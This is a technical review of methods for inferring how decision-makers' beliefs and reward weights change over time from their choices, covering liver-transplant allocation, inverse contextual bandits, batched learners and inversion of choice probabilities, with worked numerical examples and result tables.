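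Chan and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts decisions on 14,295 records from a centre it was not trained on. They compared it with two imitation models that map each offer to a decision, one linear and one a deep neural network. They also compared it with RCAL, which adds a penalty based on implied rewards, and with a version of counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning. The AUC in the table is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen declined one, so guessing would score 0.5.

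| Method | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse online learning | 0.824 | 0.677 |
| Deep imitation model | 0.803 | 0.655 |
| Linear imitation model | 0.798 | 0.647 |
| RCAL | 0.797 | 0.662 |
| Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning | 0.553 | 0.510 |

Inverse online learning improves slightly on the deep imitation model, ranking about 82 out of 100 pairs of offers correctly instead of 80. The gain is still notable because the model uses only a weighted sum for each decision and was predicting the choices of a different centre. Chan and colleagues attribute the gain to the way their policy changes over time. But the model's memory also receives the centre's previous decisions, so anything that makes successive decisions similar, such as a month in which the operating theatres are full, would also improve its predictions.

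The much lower score in the last row seems to show that clinicians' beliefs differ greatly from the truth, but the comparison is less telling than it looks. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, developed the original method to find out how doctors trade off the effects of a treatment. It first estimates what each treatment would do to each aspect of the patient's condition, then infers how much weight the doctor gives to each aspect. For a cancer patient, the reward might be

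w₁ × (expected tumour volume) + w₂ × (expected side effects)

Both weights are negative for a doctor who wants less of each. A doctor with weights of −0.7 and −0.3 will treat more aggressively than one with −0.3 and −0.7. Bica and colleagues applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. It gave the most weight to reducing fever, followed by the white blood cell count, an order that matches medical guidelines. The method matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the next best method.

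To estimate the true effects of treatments from past records, the method assumes that the records include everything that affected both the decisions and the outcomes. It also treats these effects as the ones the doctor had in mind. Bica and colleagues say they are describing how doctors effectively behave, without assuming that doctors calculate any of this. They assume fixed weights and leave changing ones to future work.

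Chan and colleagues simplified the method for the liver data. Their version estimates the true effect of accepting on survival and predicts that the clinician will choose whichever action gives longer survival. It therefore has no weights to infer and, unlike every other method in the table, does not use the clinicians' decisions to infer what they care about. An AUC of 0.553 could mean that the clinicians misjudged the effects, that the estimates of the true effects were wrong, or that clinicians cared about something other than survival. Chan and colleagues blame the method's causal assumptions, which they consider unrealistic for these data.

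### The same predictions without any beliefs

Shah and colleagues showed with mazes that a model can predict choices well while getting the agent's goals wrong, and a model can get beliefs wrong in the same way. Sometimes the choices contain too little information. Petriconi and colleagues point out that once a learner nearly always picks one option, many different believed gaps between the options lead to almost the same behavior. The weights may also change for an entirely different reason.

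*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same structure as inverse online learning. A neural network maps the history to a set of weights, and the weighted sum of the current features gives the probability of treatment. But the history is that of a single patient, and the weights change because the patient's situation has changed, so the model doesn't require the doctor to learn anything.

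When applied to antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive-care patients, the model gave all patients the same weights at the first time step. After that, the weights split into two groups, which corresponded almost perfectly to whether the patient had received antibiotics in the previous step. Patients who had received them were likely to continue, unless a rise in creatinine suggested kidney trouble. If the same weights are interpreted as beliefs, doctors seem to form a higher opinion of antibiotics each time they prescribe them and suddenly change their minds when creatinine rises.

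The model reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.84 for an ordinary neural network whose inner workings have no interpretation. High accuracy therefore doesn't favor an explanation based on beliefs over one based on the patient's condition, or over no explanation.

The problem also affects some of the evidence for inverse online learning. Chan and colleagues tested their model on three other medical datasets, on antibiotics in intensive care, steroids for cystic fibrosis and oxygen on hospital wards. These datasets follow patients over time and have no separate outcomes, so the researchers used the patient's next recorded condition as the outcome. A memory built from such a record could easily track the patient rather than the doctor's opinions. In intensive care, the gain over deep imitation was also too small to mean much, with an AUC of 0.686 ± 0.092 compared with 0.668.

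The liver data are better suited to the method, because successive offers usually concern different patients, so the memory can't simply track one person's illness. It could still track conditions at the centre, such as its staff or supply of organs. Chan and colleagues say that their method gives only "one plausible explanation" of behavior and cannot establish what went on in anyone's mind. They warn that people could misuse it to attribute false intentions to others.

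The model seems to have had little influence so far. Deuschel and colleagues do not cite it, though their work is similar, and *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* omits it from the account of earlier work on the inverse problem.

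## Inference when the learner's feedback is hidden

Chan and colleagues could estimate how clinicians learned because their record contained the outcome of every decision. Hüyük and colleagues use inverse contextual bandits to try to recover both how the learner's beliefs changed and the true payoffs from contexts and choices alone.

In the main example, a donated liver arrives and someone chooses which patient on the waiting list receives it. Each possible match has eight features, including the patient's age, the difference in weight between donor and patient, and blood test results. The reward for a match is a weighted sum of these features plus random noise.

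When the rewards are hidden, almost any belief path would normally be possible. Hüyük and colleagues narrow these down by assuming all the rewards come from one fixed set of true weights, with noise of a known size. The first of their two methods also assumes the learner updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### A learner with Gaussian beliefs

In this Bayesian version, the learner's belief about the weights is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Its mean is the learner's best estimate, and its variance measures how unsure the learner is. With a single feature, the update rule is

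1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + x² / σ²

new mean = new variance × (old mean / old variance + r × x / σ²)

Here x is the feature of the chosen match, r is the reward, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards.

Suppose the feature is a score for how urgently a patient needs a liver. The learner's belief about the feature's weight has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, and σ² is 4. The learner gives the liver to a patient with a score of 2 and receives a reward of 3. Then 1 / new variance = 1 + 4/4 = 2, so the variance falls to 0.5. The new mean is 0.5 × (0.5 + 3 × 2/4) = 1.0. This is halfway between the old mean of 0.5 and the weight of 1.5 that a reward of 3 from a score of 2 suggests, because the new evidence counts as much as the old belief.

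A reward of −1 would have moved the mean to 0, but the variance would still have fallen to 0.5, because the reward does not appear in the formula for the variance. Petriconi and colleagues use the same fact for Thompson samplers. If the observer knows σ² and how unsure the learner was at the start, it can calculate the learner's uncertainty in every round from the contexts and choices alone, so only the means are hidden.

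The learner chooses by Thompson sampling with added noise. It draws a set of weights at random from its belief, uses them to score each patient, and applies the softmax rule to the scores.

### Inferring rewards and beliefs in turn

The observer starts with a guess at the true weights and a guess at the learner's starting belief. It then repeats three steps.

1. *Draw the unseen rewards.* In the example, the observer doesn't know that the reward was 3. Suppose its current estimate of the true weight is 1, which predicts a reward of 2. Suppose it also currently thinks that the learner acted on a weight of 1.5 in the next round. A reward of 5 would have moved the learner's mean belief to exactly 1.5. The prediction from the true weight is twice as precise as the one from the next round, so the best estimate of the reward is (2 × 2 + 5) / 3 = 3. The observer draws a reward at random from a Gaussian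 distribution around 3, with a standard deviation of 1.6. In a longer record, every later round helps to estimate this reward, because it affected every later belief.

2. *Draw the weights behind each choice.* If the observer draws a reward of exactly 3, the learner's belief has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5. The observer draws two candidate weights from this belief, say 0.7 and 1.6. Suppose the learner's next choice was between two patients, and it chose the one whose urgency score was a point higher. With a choice sensitivity of 1, the probability of that choice is 0.67 if the weight is 0.7, and 0.83 if it is 1.6. The observer keeps the first candidate with probability 0.67/0.83, or about 0.8, and otherwise takes the second. If it had drawn 1.6 first, it would always have kept it. Weights that explain the choice better are therefore more likely to survive.

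3. *Re-estimate the true weights and the starting belief.* After many repetitions of the first two steps, the observer adjusts both estimates to make the sampled rewards and weights more probable. If the sampled rewards for the patient with a score of 2 average 3, they suggest a true weight of 1.5, so the observer raises its estimate from 1 towards 1.5.

In their tests, Hüyük and colleagues ran 100 rounds of re-estimation. Each used 1,000 samples, after an initial 1,000 that they discarded.

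The second step also uses the learner's actual choices, so the procedure isn't circular, even though it estimates the true weights from rewards that the observer made up using an earlier estimate of the same weights. If the learner favors urgent patients more than the current estimates predict, the sampled weights rise, which raises the sampled rewards and then the estimate of the true weight.

The observer takes the true weights to be those that the learner's beliefs seem to be approaching, which assumes that the learner interprets its feedback correctly. If the learner consistently misread its feedback, its beliefs would approach different weights, and the observer would mistake these for the true ones.

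### Assuming only that beliefs drift

The second method, which Hüyük and colleagues call nonparametric, does not assume any update rule. It treats the belief path as a random walk, in which each belief equals the previous one plus a small random step:

belief(t+1) = belief(t) + random step

The steps are independent, and small ones are more probable than large ones. The observer again alternates between drawing the weights behind each choice, as before, and drawing a whole belief path that stays close to those weights without changing too abruptly. It doesn't draw rewards, because this model doesn't include them.

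The observer has to choose the typical size of a step. With steps of zero, the method would fit a single fixed belief to the whole record. With very large steps, each belief would be independent of the others, and the observer would have to estimate it from a single choice. Hüyük and colleagues used a typical step of about 0.007 for each weight. Since random steps partly cancel out, this allows a typical change of about 0.16 over 500 rounds.

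This version doesn't model rewards, so it gives no estimate of the true payoffs. It also gives no update rule, so the observer can't tell how the learner would respond to a good or bad result. If a weight has risen from 0.5 to 1.0, this version's best forecast is that it will stay at 1.0, whereas the Bayesian version can predict that it will keep rising towards 1.5.

### Tests on seven simulated agents

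Hüyük and colleagues checked both versions against known beliefs by simulating agents that chose between two patients for each of 500 livers. The features came from real transplant data, and the true weights came from a regression on how long real patients survived. One agent knew the true weights from the start. The other three learned by the Bayesian update described above. One of them chose by posterior sampling (also called Thompson sampling), one by optimistic estimates similar to an upper confidence bound, and one greedily.

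The last three agents did not learn from rewards. They started with equal weights on all eight features. One kept these for 250 rounds and then switched to the true weights in a single step, as clinicians might when a new guideline appears. Another moved to the true weights at a steady rate. The third reached the true weights halfway through and then gradually went back to equal weights.

The table gives the mean error of the inferred beliefs over five runs. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the inferred and actual weights. The uniform guess puts equal weight on every feature throughout. The fixed-payoff method is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one set of weights to the whole record.

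| Agent | Uniform guess | Fixed-payoff method | Bayesian version | Nonparametric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights | 0.477 | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Optimistic | 0.391 | 0.241 | 0.121 | 0.152 |
| Greedy | 0.385 | 0.248 | 0.120 | 0.149 |
| Sudden switch | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Steady change | 0.238 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
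| Learns, then regresses | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Fitting each round separately did very poorly, with an error of over 1.1 for every agent. The Bayesian version's advantage over the fixed-payoff method is less certain. For the posterior-sampling agent, the Bayesian version had an error of 0.140, compared with 0.206 for the fixed-payoff method. The fixed-payoff figure has a standard error of 0.09, so five runs are too few to show that the Bayesian version is better. The fixed-payoff method also did badly on the agent that knew the true weights, even though the method's assumptions were correct for that agent. The standard error there was 0.24, which suggests that at least one run went badly wrong.

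The optimistic and greedy agents update their beliefs as the Bayesian version assumes but choose by a different rule. This mismatch did no visible harm, since the errors for both agents were about 0.12.

Assuming the wrong update rule increased the error much more. The two sets of weights used by the agent that switches suddenly are 0.477 apart, so any fixed estimate must have an average error of at least half that, or about 0.238. The uniform guess has exactly this error because it is right for the first 250 rounds. The Bayesian version's error was 0.234, barely better than that of the fixed guess. A Bayesian learner's beliefs change quickly at first and then more slowly, because each new observation counts for less than the one before, so this model cannot easily represent an agent that learns nothing for 250 rounds and then learns everything at once.

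The nonparametric version scored 0.150 for the same agent, although it assumes beliefs change smoothly. Each weight jumped by only about 0.06 on average, and a random walk with these steps can cover that distance in a few dozen rounds.

In the simulation mentioned earlier, where the decision-maker switched to a new policy and back, the nonparametric version and the best method that divided the record were about equally accurate, with errors of 0.308 and 0.310.

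For the two agents that changed gradually, the results give little evidence about whether either version followed the change. A fixed estimate halfway between equal weights and the true weights would have had an error of about 0.12, lower than that of any method in the table.

The Bayesian version's estimates of the true weights were less affected when the update rule was wrong. For the agent that switched suddenly, the error in these estimates was 0.161, compared with 0.237 for the fixed-payoff method. An observer with the wrong update rule can therefore be roughly right about the true payoffs but wrong about when the learner discovered them. For the agent that regressed, however, the error was 0.246, almost the same as the fixed-payoff method's 0.251. T-REX, a method that assumes later choices earned more than earlier ones, had errors above 1.4 for every agent.

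These tests gave the Bayesian version the true choice sensitivity and the true amount of noise in the rewards, which nobody knows for real clinicians. Hüyük and colleagues did test one other wrong assumption by simulating agents whose rewards depended on the squares of three of the features, while every method still assumed that rewards depended on the features themselves. One of their two versions remained the most accurate for all six agents whose weights changed, but the fixed-payoff method did best for the agent that knew the true weights.

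They also compared how well each method reproduced the agents' choice probabilities. For the posterior-sampling agent, the fixed-payoff method did almost as well as the Bayesian version, with distances of 0.025 and 0.024 from the true probabilities, even though the fixed-payoff method's belief error was nearly 50% larger. The nonparametric version did worse than both, at 0.036, but its belief estimates were more accurate than the fixed-payoff method's.

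### Liver allocation from 1995 to 2020

Hüyük and colleagues then applied the nonparametric version to American liver transplants between 1995 and 2020. They sampled 2,500 of the 31,059 transplants with complete data, or about two a week. For each liver, the model's options were the patient who received it and two others drawn at random from the waiting list. The weights therefore describe how recipients differed from other waiting patients, some of whom may not have been realistic candidates for that liver.

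They report each feature's relative importance, which is the size of its weight divided by the total size of all eight weights. This removes the unknown scale, so relative importance does not change if clinicians choose more or less consistently overall. But a feature can lose relative importance because another gains weight. If three features have weights of 2, 1 and 1, the first has a relative importance of a half. If the second weight rises to 3, the first feature's relative importance falls to a third, although clinicians care about it as much as before.

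In 2000, creatinine and INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots, were two of the least important features. Both became considerably more important during the 2000s, after the MELD score, which gives them its largest weights, was introduced in 2002. Their importance fell towards the end of the decade and rose again from 2015. Hüyük and colleagues attribute the fall to a growing number of exceptions, which gave priority to patients whose MELD blood tests did not reflect conditions such as liver cancer. They attribute the later rise to a 2015 cap on these exceptions. The method used no information about any of these events.

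Hüyük and colleagues warn that an observer must know beforehand when a change might have happened. They say it would be invalid to run the method on data and then "fish for" trends to explain. The rise after 2002 comes closest to meeting this standard, because anyone who knew how the MELD score works could have predicted which features would gain importance and when. The explanations for the later changes are weaker, because liver policy changed so many times over 25 years that almost any turning point would be close to some event.

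Bilirubin, the third blood test in the MELD score, did not gain importance until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that because the score gives bilirubin less weight, it may have mattered less until patients on the list became sicker. They leave this explanation for others to investigate. They proposed it after seeing the result, so the same data cannot confirm it.

Chan and colleagues also found that the inferred weight on MELD fell after the score was introduced, but they suggested that clinicians had become reluctant to rely on a single score. If exceptions caused the decline instead, clinicians' opinion of the score may not have changed. The inferred weights are compatible with both explanations.

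Testing the model's predictions would not settle the matter either. Hüyük and colleagues point out that the usual test, holding back part of the record, does not work here because leaving out some choices changes the inferred belief path.

### Learning in batches

The Bayesian version is slow because it repeatedly samples a reward and a set of weights for every round. It also assumes that the learner updates after every choice, whereas many recommendation systems update only after a large batch of choices. *IBCB* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method for learners that update in batches.

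After each batch, the learner estimates the weights by ridge regression, which fits all the rewards so far but pulls the estimates slightly towards zero. It then uses the same estimates for the whole of the next batch, choosing by an upper confidence bound. Each choice therefore tells the observer that

estimate for chosen option + its bonus ≥ estimate for rejected option + its bonus

An observer that knows how strongly the learner explores can calculate the bonuses from the contexts and earlier choices. But the learner's estimates also depend on the hidden rewards. Xu and colleagues replace each hidden reward with the average reward that the true weights would produce. Each choice then gives a linear inequality in which only the true weights are unknown.

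Suppose there is one feature and, after the first batch, the learner's estimate is on average 0.9 times the true weight θ. In the next batch, it has to choose between an option with a feature value of 2 and one with a value of 1. If the bonuses are 0.25 and 0.13 and the learner picks the second option, then

0.9θ + 0.13 ≥ 1.8θ + 0.25

so θ can be at most about −0.13. Both the bonus and any positive weight would have favored the first option, so the learner must have believed that the feature lowers the reward.

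Twenty batches of 1,000 choices among ten options give up to 180,000 inequalities. Many sets of weights may satisfy them, so Xu and colleagues choose the set with the lowest sum of squares. Minimizing a sum of squares under linear inequalities is a quadratic programme, which existing software solves quickly. In the example, the answer would be −0.13.

Replacing the rewards with their averages is an approximation, because the learner responded to the rewards it received. An unlucky learner might reject an option that is better under the true weights, and its choices would then give a misleading inequality. Much of this luck averages out in batches of 1,000. Using averages also means assuming that the learner believed what an average learner would have believed after making the same choices, so the method does not infer an individual learner's belief path.

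For a learner that uses Thompson sampling, the bonus is random and averages zero. Weights of zero would then satisfy every inequality, so Xu and colleagues require a small positive difference between the options. This number is arbitrary, and the size of the inferred weights depends on it. Even with an upper-confidence-bound learner, doubling the assumed bonus doubles the weights, so the observer must know how strongly the learner explores to get the scale right. The ranking of the options by estimated reward stays the same.

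Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on film recommendations based on 100,000 ratings from the website MovieLens. They measured how often the inferred weights picked the same option as the learner's final policy:

| Method | Simulated data, upper confidence bound | MovieLens, upper confidence bound | MovieLens, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBCB | 85.6% | 88.4% | 84.4% |
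| Fixed-payoff method | 82.8% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| Direct imitation | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| Bayesian inverse contextual bandits | 80.0% | 76.7% | 75.9% |

IBCB beat the fixed-payoff method by two or three percentage points for the upper-confidence-bound learners, but lost to it for Thompson sampling on MovieLens. Xu and colleagues think IBCB lost there because it doesn't account for the randomness of Thompson sampling. The practical differences on MovieLens were tiny. With the upper-confidence-bound learner, for example, the average reward was 0.192 for IBCB and 0.189 for the fixed-payoff method.

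IBCB had a larger advantage when the observer saw only the first half of the record, in which the learner was less experienced, as expected of a method that allows for exploration. On the simulated data, it matched 77.5% of the final policy's choices, compared with 71.8% for the fixed-payoff method and 65.6% for direct imitation.

The last row of the table is an unfair test of the accuracy of Bayesian inverse contextual bandits, because the method was so slow that Xu and colleagues trained it on a random 1% of the simulated choices and 0.5% of the MovieLens choices. That left about 100 MovieLens choices for estimating 50 weights. With only the first half of the MovieLens record, it had about 50 choices, and its agreement fell to 32.5%. The comparison does show that IBCB is much faster. It took 7 seconds on all the simulated data, while the Bayesian method took 86 seconds on 1% of it.

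### Discarding the early choices

An observer who wants only a good policy can ignore how the learner's beliefs changed. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, discard the choices the learner made early on, while it was still exploring, and imitate the rest. They prove that if the learner keeps improving and the best option is always better than the others by some minimum amount, the loss from using the copied policy shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of rounds, which is the same rate as for a standard learner that sees every reward.

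The observer has to decide how many early choices to discard, because keeping too many means copying the learner's mistakes and discarding too many leaves little to learn from. One rule that Kong and colleagues tested discards the first N^0.9 of N rounds, or 3,981 out of 10,000. In simulations with 200 options and 50 features, an observer that imitated the whole record estimated the weights less accurately than the learner did. With the best cutoff, which they could find only by comparing the results with the true weights, the observer was about as accurate as the learner. The N^0.9 rule did poorly on short records but approached that accuracy on long ones.

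The comparison covered only the direction of the weights (their sizes relative to one another), not their scale, so the conclusion that the learner's utility function is "entirely recoverable" goes too far. The guarantee also requires the learner to pick the truly best option more than half the time in every context after the early rounds, which excludes learners that settle on a wrong belief.

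## Reading beliefs directly from choice probabilities

Discarding the early choices gives the observer a better policy to copy, but it removes the best evidence of what the learner believed while it was still undecided. Petriconi and colleagues instead use the rounds in which the learner was undecided and ignore most of the others. Their method uses the learner's choice probabilities in one round to calculate how much better the learner then believed one option was than another. It doesn't have to reconstruct rewards or link each belief to the next. The limit that Guo and colleagues proved doesn't apply, because it concerns estimates of the true payoffs.

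### A choice rule the observer can invert

The method starts from a Bayesian learner that has a payoff belief and an uncertainty for each option. It chooses option a with probability

v((belief about a − threshold) / uncertainty about a)

Here v is a fixed increasing function that turns any number into a probability. The learner uses the same threshold for every option and sets it so that the probabilities add up to 1.

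Suppose the learner believes that A's reward is 2.0, with an uncertainty of 0.2, and that B's is 1.5, with an uncertainty of 0.4. Let v(x) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the threshold is about 1.83, A's believed reward is above it by 0.83 times A's uncertainty, and B's is below it by 0.83 times B's uncertainty. The learner therefore chooses A with probability v(0.83) = 0.80 and B with probability v(−0.83) = 0.20.

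*LITE* (Menet, Hübotter and colleagues, 2025) introduced this rule as a fast approximation to Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler picks A when its random draw for A is higher than its draws for all the other options. The highest of those other draws varies, but the rule replaces it with a fixed threshold. In the paper's tests on artificial beliefs, the normal curve misplaced 4.65% of the probability on average, compared with an exact calculation.

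A second curve misplaced 9.89%. It reproduces the learner that O'Donoghue and Lattimore (2021) describe in *Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling*. That learner is known to be no-regret, but nobody has shown the same for the normal curve. Petriconi and colleagues use both curves.

### From probabilities to a believed gap

To invert the rule, the observer first needs the uncertainties. If the noise in the rewards is Gaussian and the learner treats the options as unrelated, the uncertainty about an option is

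1 / √(1 / prior variance + number of tries / noise variance)

As with the Gaussian learner in the previous section, the uncertainty doesn't depend on the rewards, so the observer can calculate it just by counting choices. If both variances are 1, the uncertainty is 0.20 for an option the learner has tried 24 times and 0.41 for one it has tried 5 times.

Next, the observer looks up the number z at which the curve v equals the option's choice probability. By the choice rule, z is (belief − threshold) / uncertainty, so

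belief = z × uncertainty + threshold

The observer doesn't know the threshold, but subtracting one option's belief from another's removes it:

believed gap = z(ref) × uncertainty(ref) − z(a) × uncertainty(a)

"Ref" is a reference option. Petriconi and colleagues use the option the learner chose most often over the whole record. The gap can be negative, since the learner may once have thought this option was worse than others.

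On the normal curve, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 correspond to z values of 0.84 and −0.84. If the uncertainty is 0.2 for the reference and 0.4 for the other option, the believed gap is 0.84 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.4, or about 0.50.

As usual, the observer recovers only the gap between the two beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. The assumed prior and noise set the gap's scale. Doubling the standard deviations of both would double every uncertainty and every inferred gap.

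Economists have long inverted choice probabilities in a similar way for people who already know their options. They use a 1993 result by Hotz and Miller, which *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024) restates. Petriconi and colleagues add uncertainties that shrink as the learner gains experience.

### Why a confident learner is hard to read

Suppose the learner in the example chooses the reference with probability 0.99 instead of 0.8. The believed gap is then about 1.40. If the observer's estimate of the probability is off by 0.005, the inferred gap could be as low as 1.30 or as high as 1.55. The same error at 0.8 changes the gap by only about 0.01, because the cumulative normal curve is steeper there than at probabilities near 0 or 1, where it is nearly flat.

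The contrast is smaller for an observer who estimates the probabilities by counting, because counts give more precise estimates near 0 and 1. With 400 choices, the standard error is 0.02 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.005 at 0.99, so the inferred gap is off by about 8% in both cases. But the estimate can fail when the learner is even more certain. If it picks the other option on average once in 1,000 rounds, there is a 67% chance that this option never appears in 400 choices, and the inferred gap is then infinite.

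The observer can therefore read beliefs only while the learner is still undecided. Petriconi and colleagues restrict the method to "relevant rounds", in which the learner picked an option other than the reference and both options had at least a minimum probability. A minimum of 0.2 would just include the first example and exclude the second.

Raising the minimum makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to estimate from. It also limits which beliefs the observer can find. At a minimum of 0.4, with two options and the uncertainties in the example, the believed gap can't exceed 0.15, so the observer uses only rounds in which the learner was almost indifferent.

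Petriconi and colleagues prove that, in each relevant round, the error in the gap is at most the error in the probabilities, multiplied by the sum of the two uncertainties and by the steepest slope of the inverted curve in the permitted range. For the normal curve, the slope of the inverted curve is 3.6 at a probability of 0.8 and 37.5 at 0.99.

For the whole record, they add up the errors in the relevant rounds and divide by the total number of rounds. They prove that for a no-regret learner, this overall error shrinks towards zero as the record grows. It shrinks partly because the uncertainties shrink and partly because relevant rounds become rare. For example, an observer who can read 100 of 2,000 rounds, with an average error of 0.2 in those rounds, gets an overall error of 0.01. A low overall error can therefore mean that few rounds could be read, as Petriconi and colleagues point out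 about their own results with eight options.

### Where the probabilities come from

Estimating the choice probabilities is the hardest part of the method. A single choice of A shows only that A's probability was above zero, so the observer needs either many choices made while the agent's beliefs stay the same or a model of how the probabilities change over time.

Learners that update in batches, like those that Xu and colleagues study, provide such choices. The share of a batch's choices that go to an option estimates the learner's probability of choosing it. In *Batched Thompson Sampling*, Kalkanlı and Özgür (2021) give two examples of batched settings, medical trials, which treat many patients at once, and online marketing, where millions of responses can arrive each second.

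The batches have to be large. With four options and 20,000 choices, Petriconi and colleagues' formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.094 of the true probability for batches of 500, and within 0.043 for batches of 2,000. This bound holds only if the minimum probability is more than twice the error, or about 0.19 for batches of 500. Larger batches give more accurate estimates but fewer of them, since 20,000 choices contain 40 batches of 500 and only 10 of 2,000.

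Real learners may use batches of unequal length. In Kalkanlı and Özgür's scheme, the first batch ends as soon as the learner has tried two different options, and later batches get longer. The learner does about as well as one that updates after every choice. However, its batches are shortest when it is least decided, which is when the observer most needs data.

An observer could also rerun the learner, though this is possible only with a copy of a program, not with a doctor. In one set of simulations, Petriconi and colleagues sampled up to 500 extra choices in every round without letting the learner learn from them. With eight options, even 100 extra choices were often too few.

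They also tried estimating the probabilities from the learner's last 20, 50 or 100 choices, which requires only an ordinary record. These estimates have no guarantee, because the learner's beliefs change during those choices. The test allowed errors of up to 0.1 in the probabilities, but with a window of 20 choices, the estimate for an option chosen half the time already has a standard error of 0.11. The estimates generally improved as the learners settled, but by then fewer rounds were relevant.

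If the learner is a program, its operator may be able to supply the choice probabilities. Some algorithms calculate them before each choice, but Thompson samplers don't. *Counterfactual Inference under Thompson Sampling* (Jeunen, 2025) gives exact formulas for a Thompson sampler's probabilities. The formulas take the learner's beliefs as inputs, so an operator who can use them already knows the beliefs the observer is trying to infer.

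### Tests on batched learners

In the main simulations, learners chose among four options with true payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Petriconi and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 20,000 choices for each batch size (500, 1,000 and 2,000), using the second curve. The observer knew the curve, the prior and the noise level, so all the error in recovering the believed gaps came from estimating the choice probabilities.

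The results matched the theory. A higher minimum probability made the inversion more stable and left fewer relevant rounds. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities.

But these simulations are a weak test of how well the method follows changing beliefs. The learner starts with the same belief about all four options. In a first batch of 500 rounds, it tries each about 125 times, which reduces its uncertainty about each from 1 to 0.09. With average luck, it then chooses the best option about 91% of the time and the second best about 9%. At a minimum probability of 0.2, most of the relevant rounds must therefore come from the first batch, when the learner had not yet used any feedback and every believed gap was zero. Larger batches make this worse, because the learner is even surer by the second batch.

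### Learners that follow a different rule

The observer may not know which rule the learner uses. The same choice probabilities then imply different gaps, as the table shows for two options with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4:

| Choice rule | Gap if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Thompson sampling | 0.11 | 0.38 | 1.04 |
| Threshold rule, normal curve | 0.15 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
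| Threshold rule, second curve | 0.24 | 0.66 | 2.46 |

The first row uses an exact formula for two options, in which the gap is z times the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. The normal curve uses the sum of the uncertainties instead, so it overstates a Thompson sampler's believed gap by 34% here, and by up to 41% when the uncertainties are equal. More data would not reduce this error. The absolute difference between the rules' estimates is smallest when the learner is undecided, which is another reason to avoid the later rounds.

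Petriconi and colleagues tested the method on Thompson sampling and two other algorithms, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. Like Thompson sampling, both choose at random and explore less as they gain experience, but they calculate payoff estimates differently from a Bayesian learner. The observer had the exact choice probabilities over 2,000 rounds, and the minimum was 0.4.

With two or four options, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. The normal curve gave smaller errors than the second curve for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration. The error was limited when the learner followed the threshold rule but the observer used the wrong curve.

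These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Petriconi and colleagues kept only the runs in which the learner's choice probabilities always stayed within 0.2 of those the assumed rule would produce, because their guarantee requires it. With eight options and the normal curve, only three of the 100 runs with Maillard sampling met this condition. The minimum of 0.4 also limits the test to the rounds in which using the wrong rule matters least.

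People may also depart from the rule by favoring uncertain options. In the experiment with safe and risky options, Tomov and colleagues found that an extra point of uncertainty about an option attracted people about as much as an extra point of expected reward. Suppose someone expects the same reward from two options, with uncertainties of 1 and 3 points. By the study's estimates, this person picks the more uncertain option 64% of the time. An observer using the normal curve would conclude that the person expects 1.4 more points from that option.

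### A wrong prior or noise level

The observer needs to know how unsure the learner initially was about each option's reward, but not what reward it expected. In an appendix, Petriconi and colleagues test what happens if the observer is wrong about this uncertainty. They multiply the assumed prior variance of one of four options by 1/4, 1/2, 2 or 4 and give the observer the exact choice probabilities.

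The errors were largest early on and generally faded as the learner gained experience, because the assumed prior has less effect on the calculated uncertainty after more tries. If the true prior variance is 1 and the observer assumes 4, the calculated uncertainty is 2 instead of 1 before any tries, but 0.203 instead of 0.200 after 24. The errors were worst when the wrong prior belonged to the best option, because that option was part of every comparison. Unfortunately, the learner is also most undecided in the early rounds, when the prior matters most.

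Assuming the wrong noise level, which Petriconi and colleagues don't test, would cause a more lasting error. After many tries, the uncertainty is close to the standard deviation of the noise divided by the square root of the number of tries. An observer who assumes twice the true standard deviation will therefore infer gaps about twice their true size, however long the record is.

Counting choices is also not enough to determine a learner's uncertainty when each reward is a success or a failure, such as a click or a patient's survival. Under the counting rule from the first section, the uncertainty after 20 tries is 0.10 if ten succeeded but 0.06 if nineteen did. The inversion requires this uncertainty, which the observer can't calculate without the hidden feedback.

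## When a biased way of learning looks like a different goal

Assuming the wrong update rule can cause a worse error than assuming the wrong prior or noise level. If a learner gives too much weight to bad outcomes but the observer assumes it learns correctly, the observer will attribute the learner's odd choices to the learner's goals.

### One choice, two explanations

Suppose an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a learner sees the outcome in every round, even when it chose something else. After a win, the learner moves its belief 0.1 of the way towards 1. After a miss, it moves 0.3 of the way towards 0. If p is the option's win rate and b is the belief, the average change per round is

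0.1 × p × (1 − b) − 0.3 × (1 − p) × b

The belief keeps fluctuating, but its average settles where this change is zero:

b = 0.1p / (0.1p + 0.3(1 − p))

For p = 0.5, this gives 0.05/0.2, or 0.25. The learner therefore prefers a sure 0.4 to an option that really yields 0.5.

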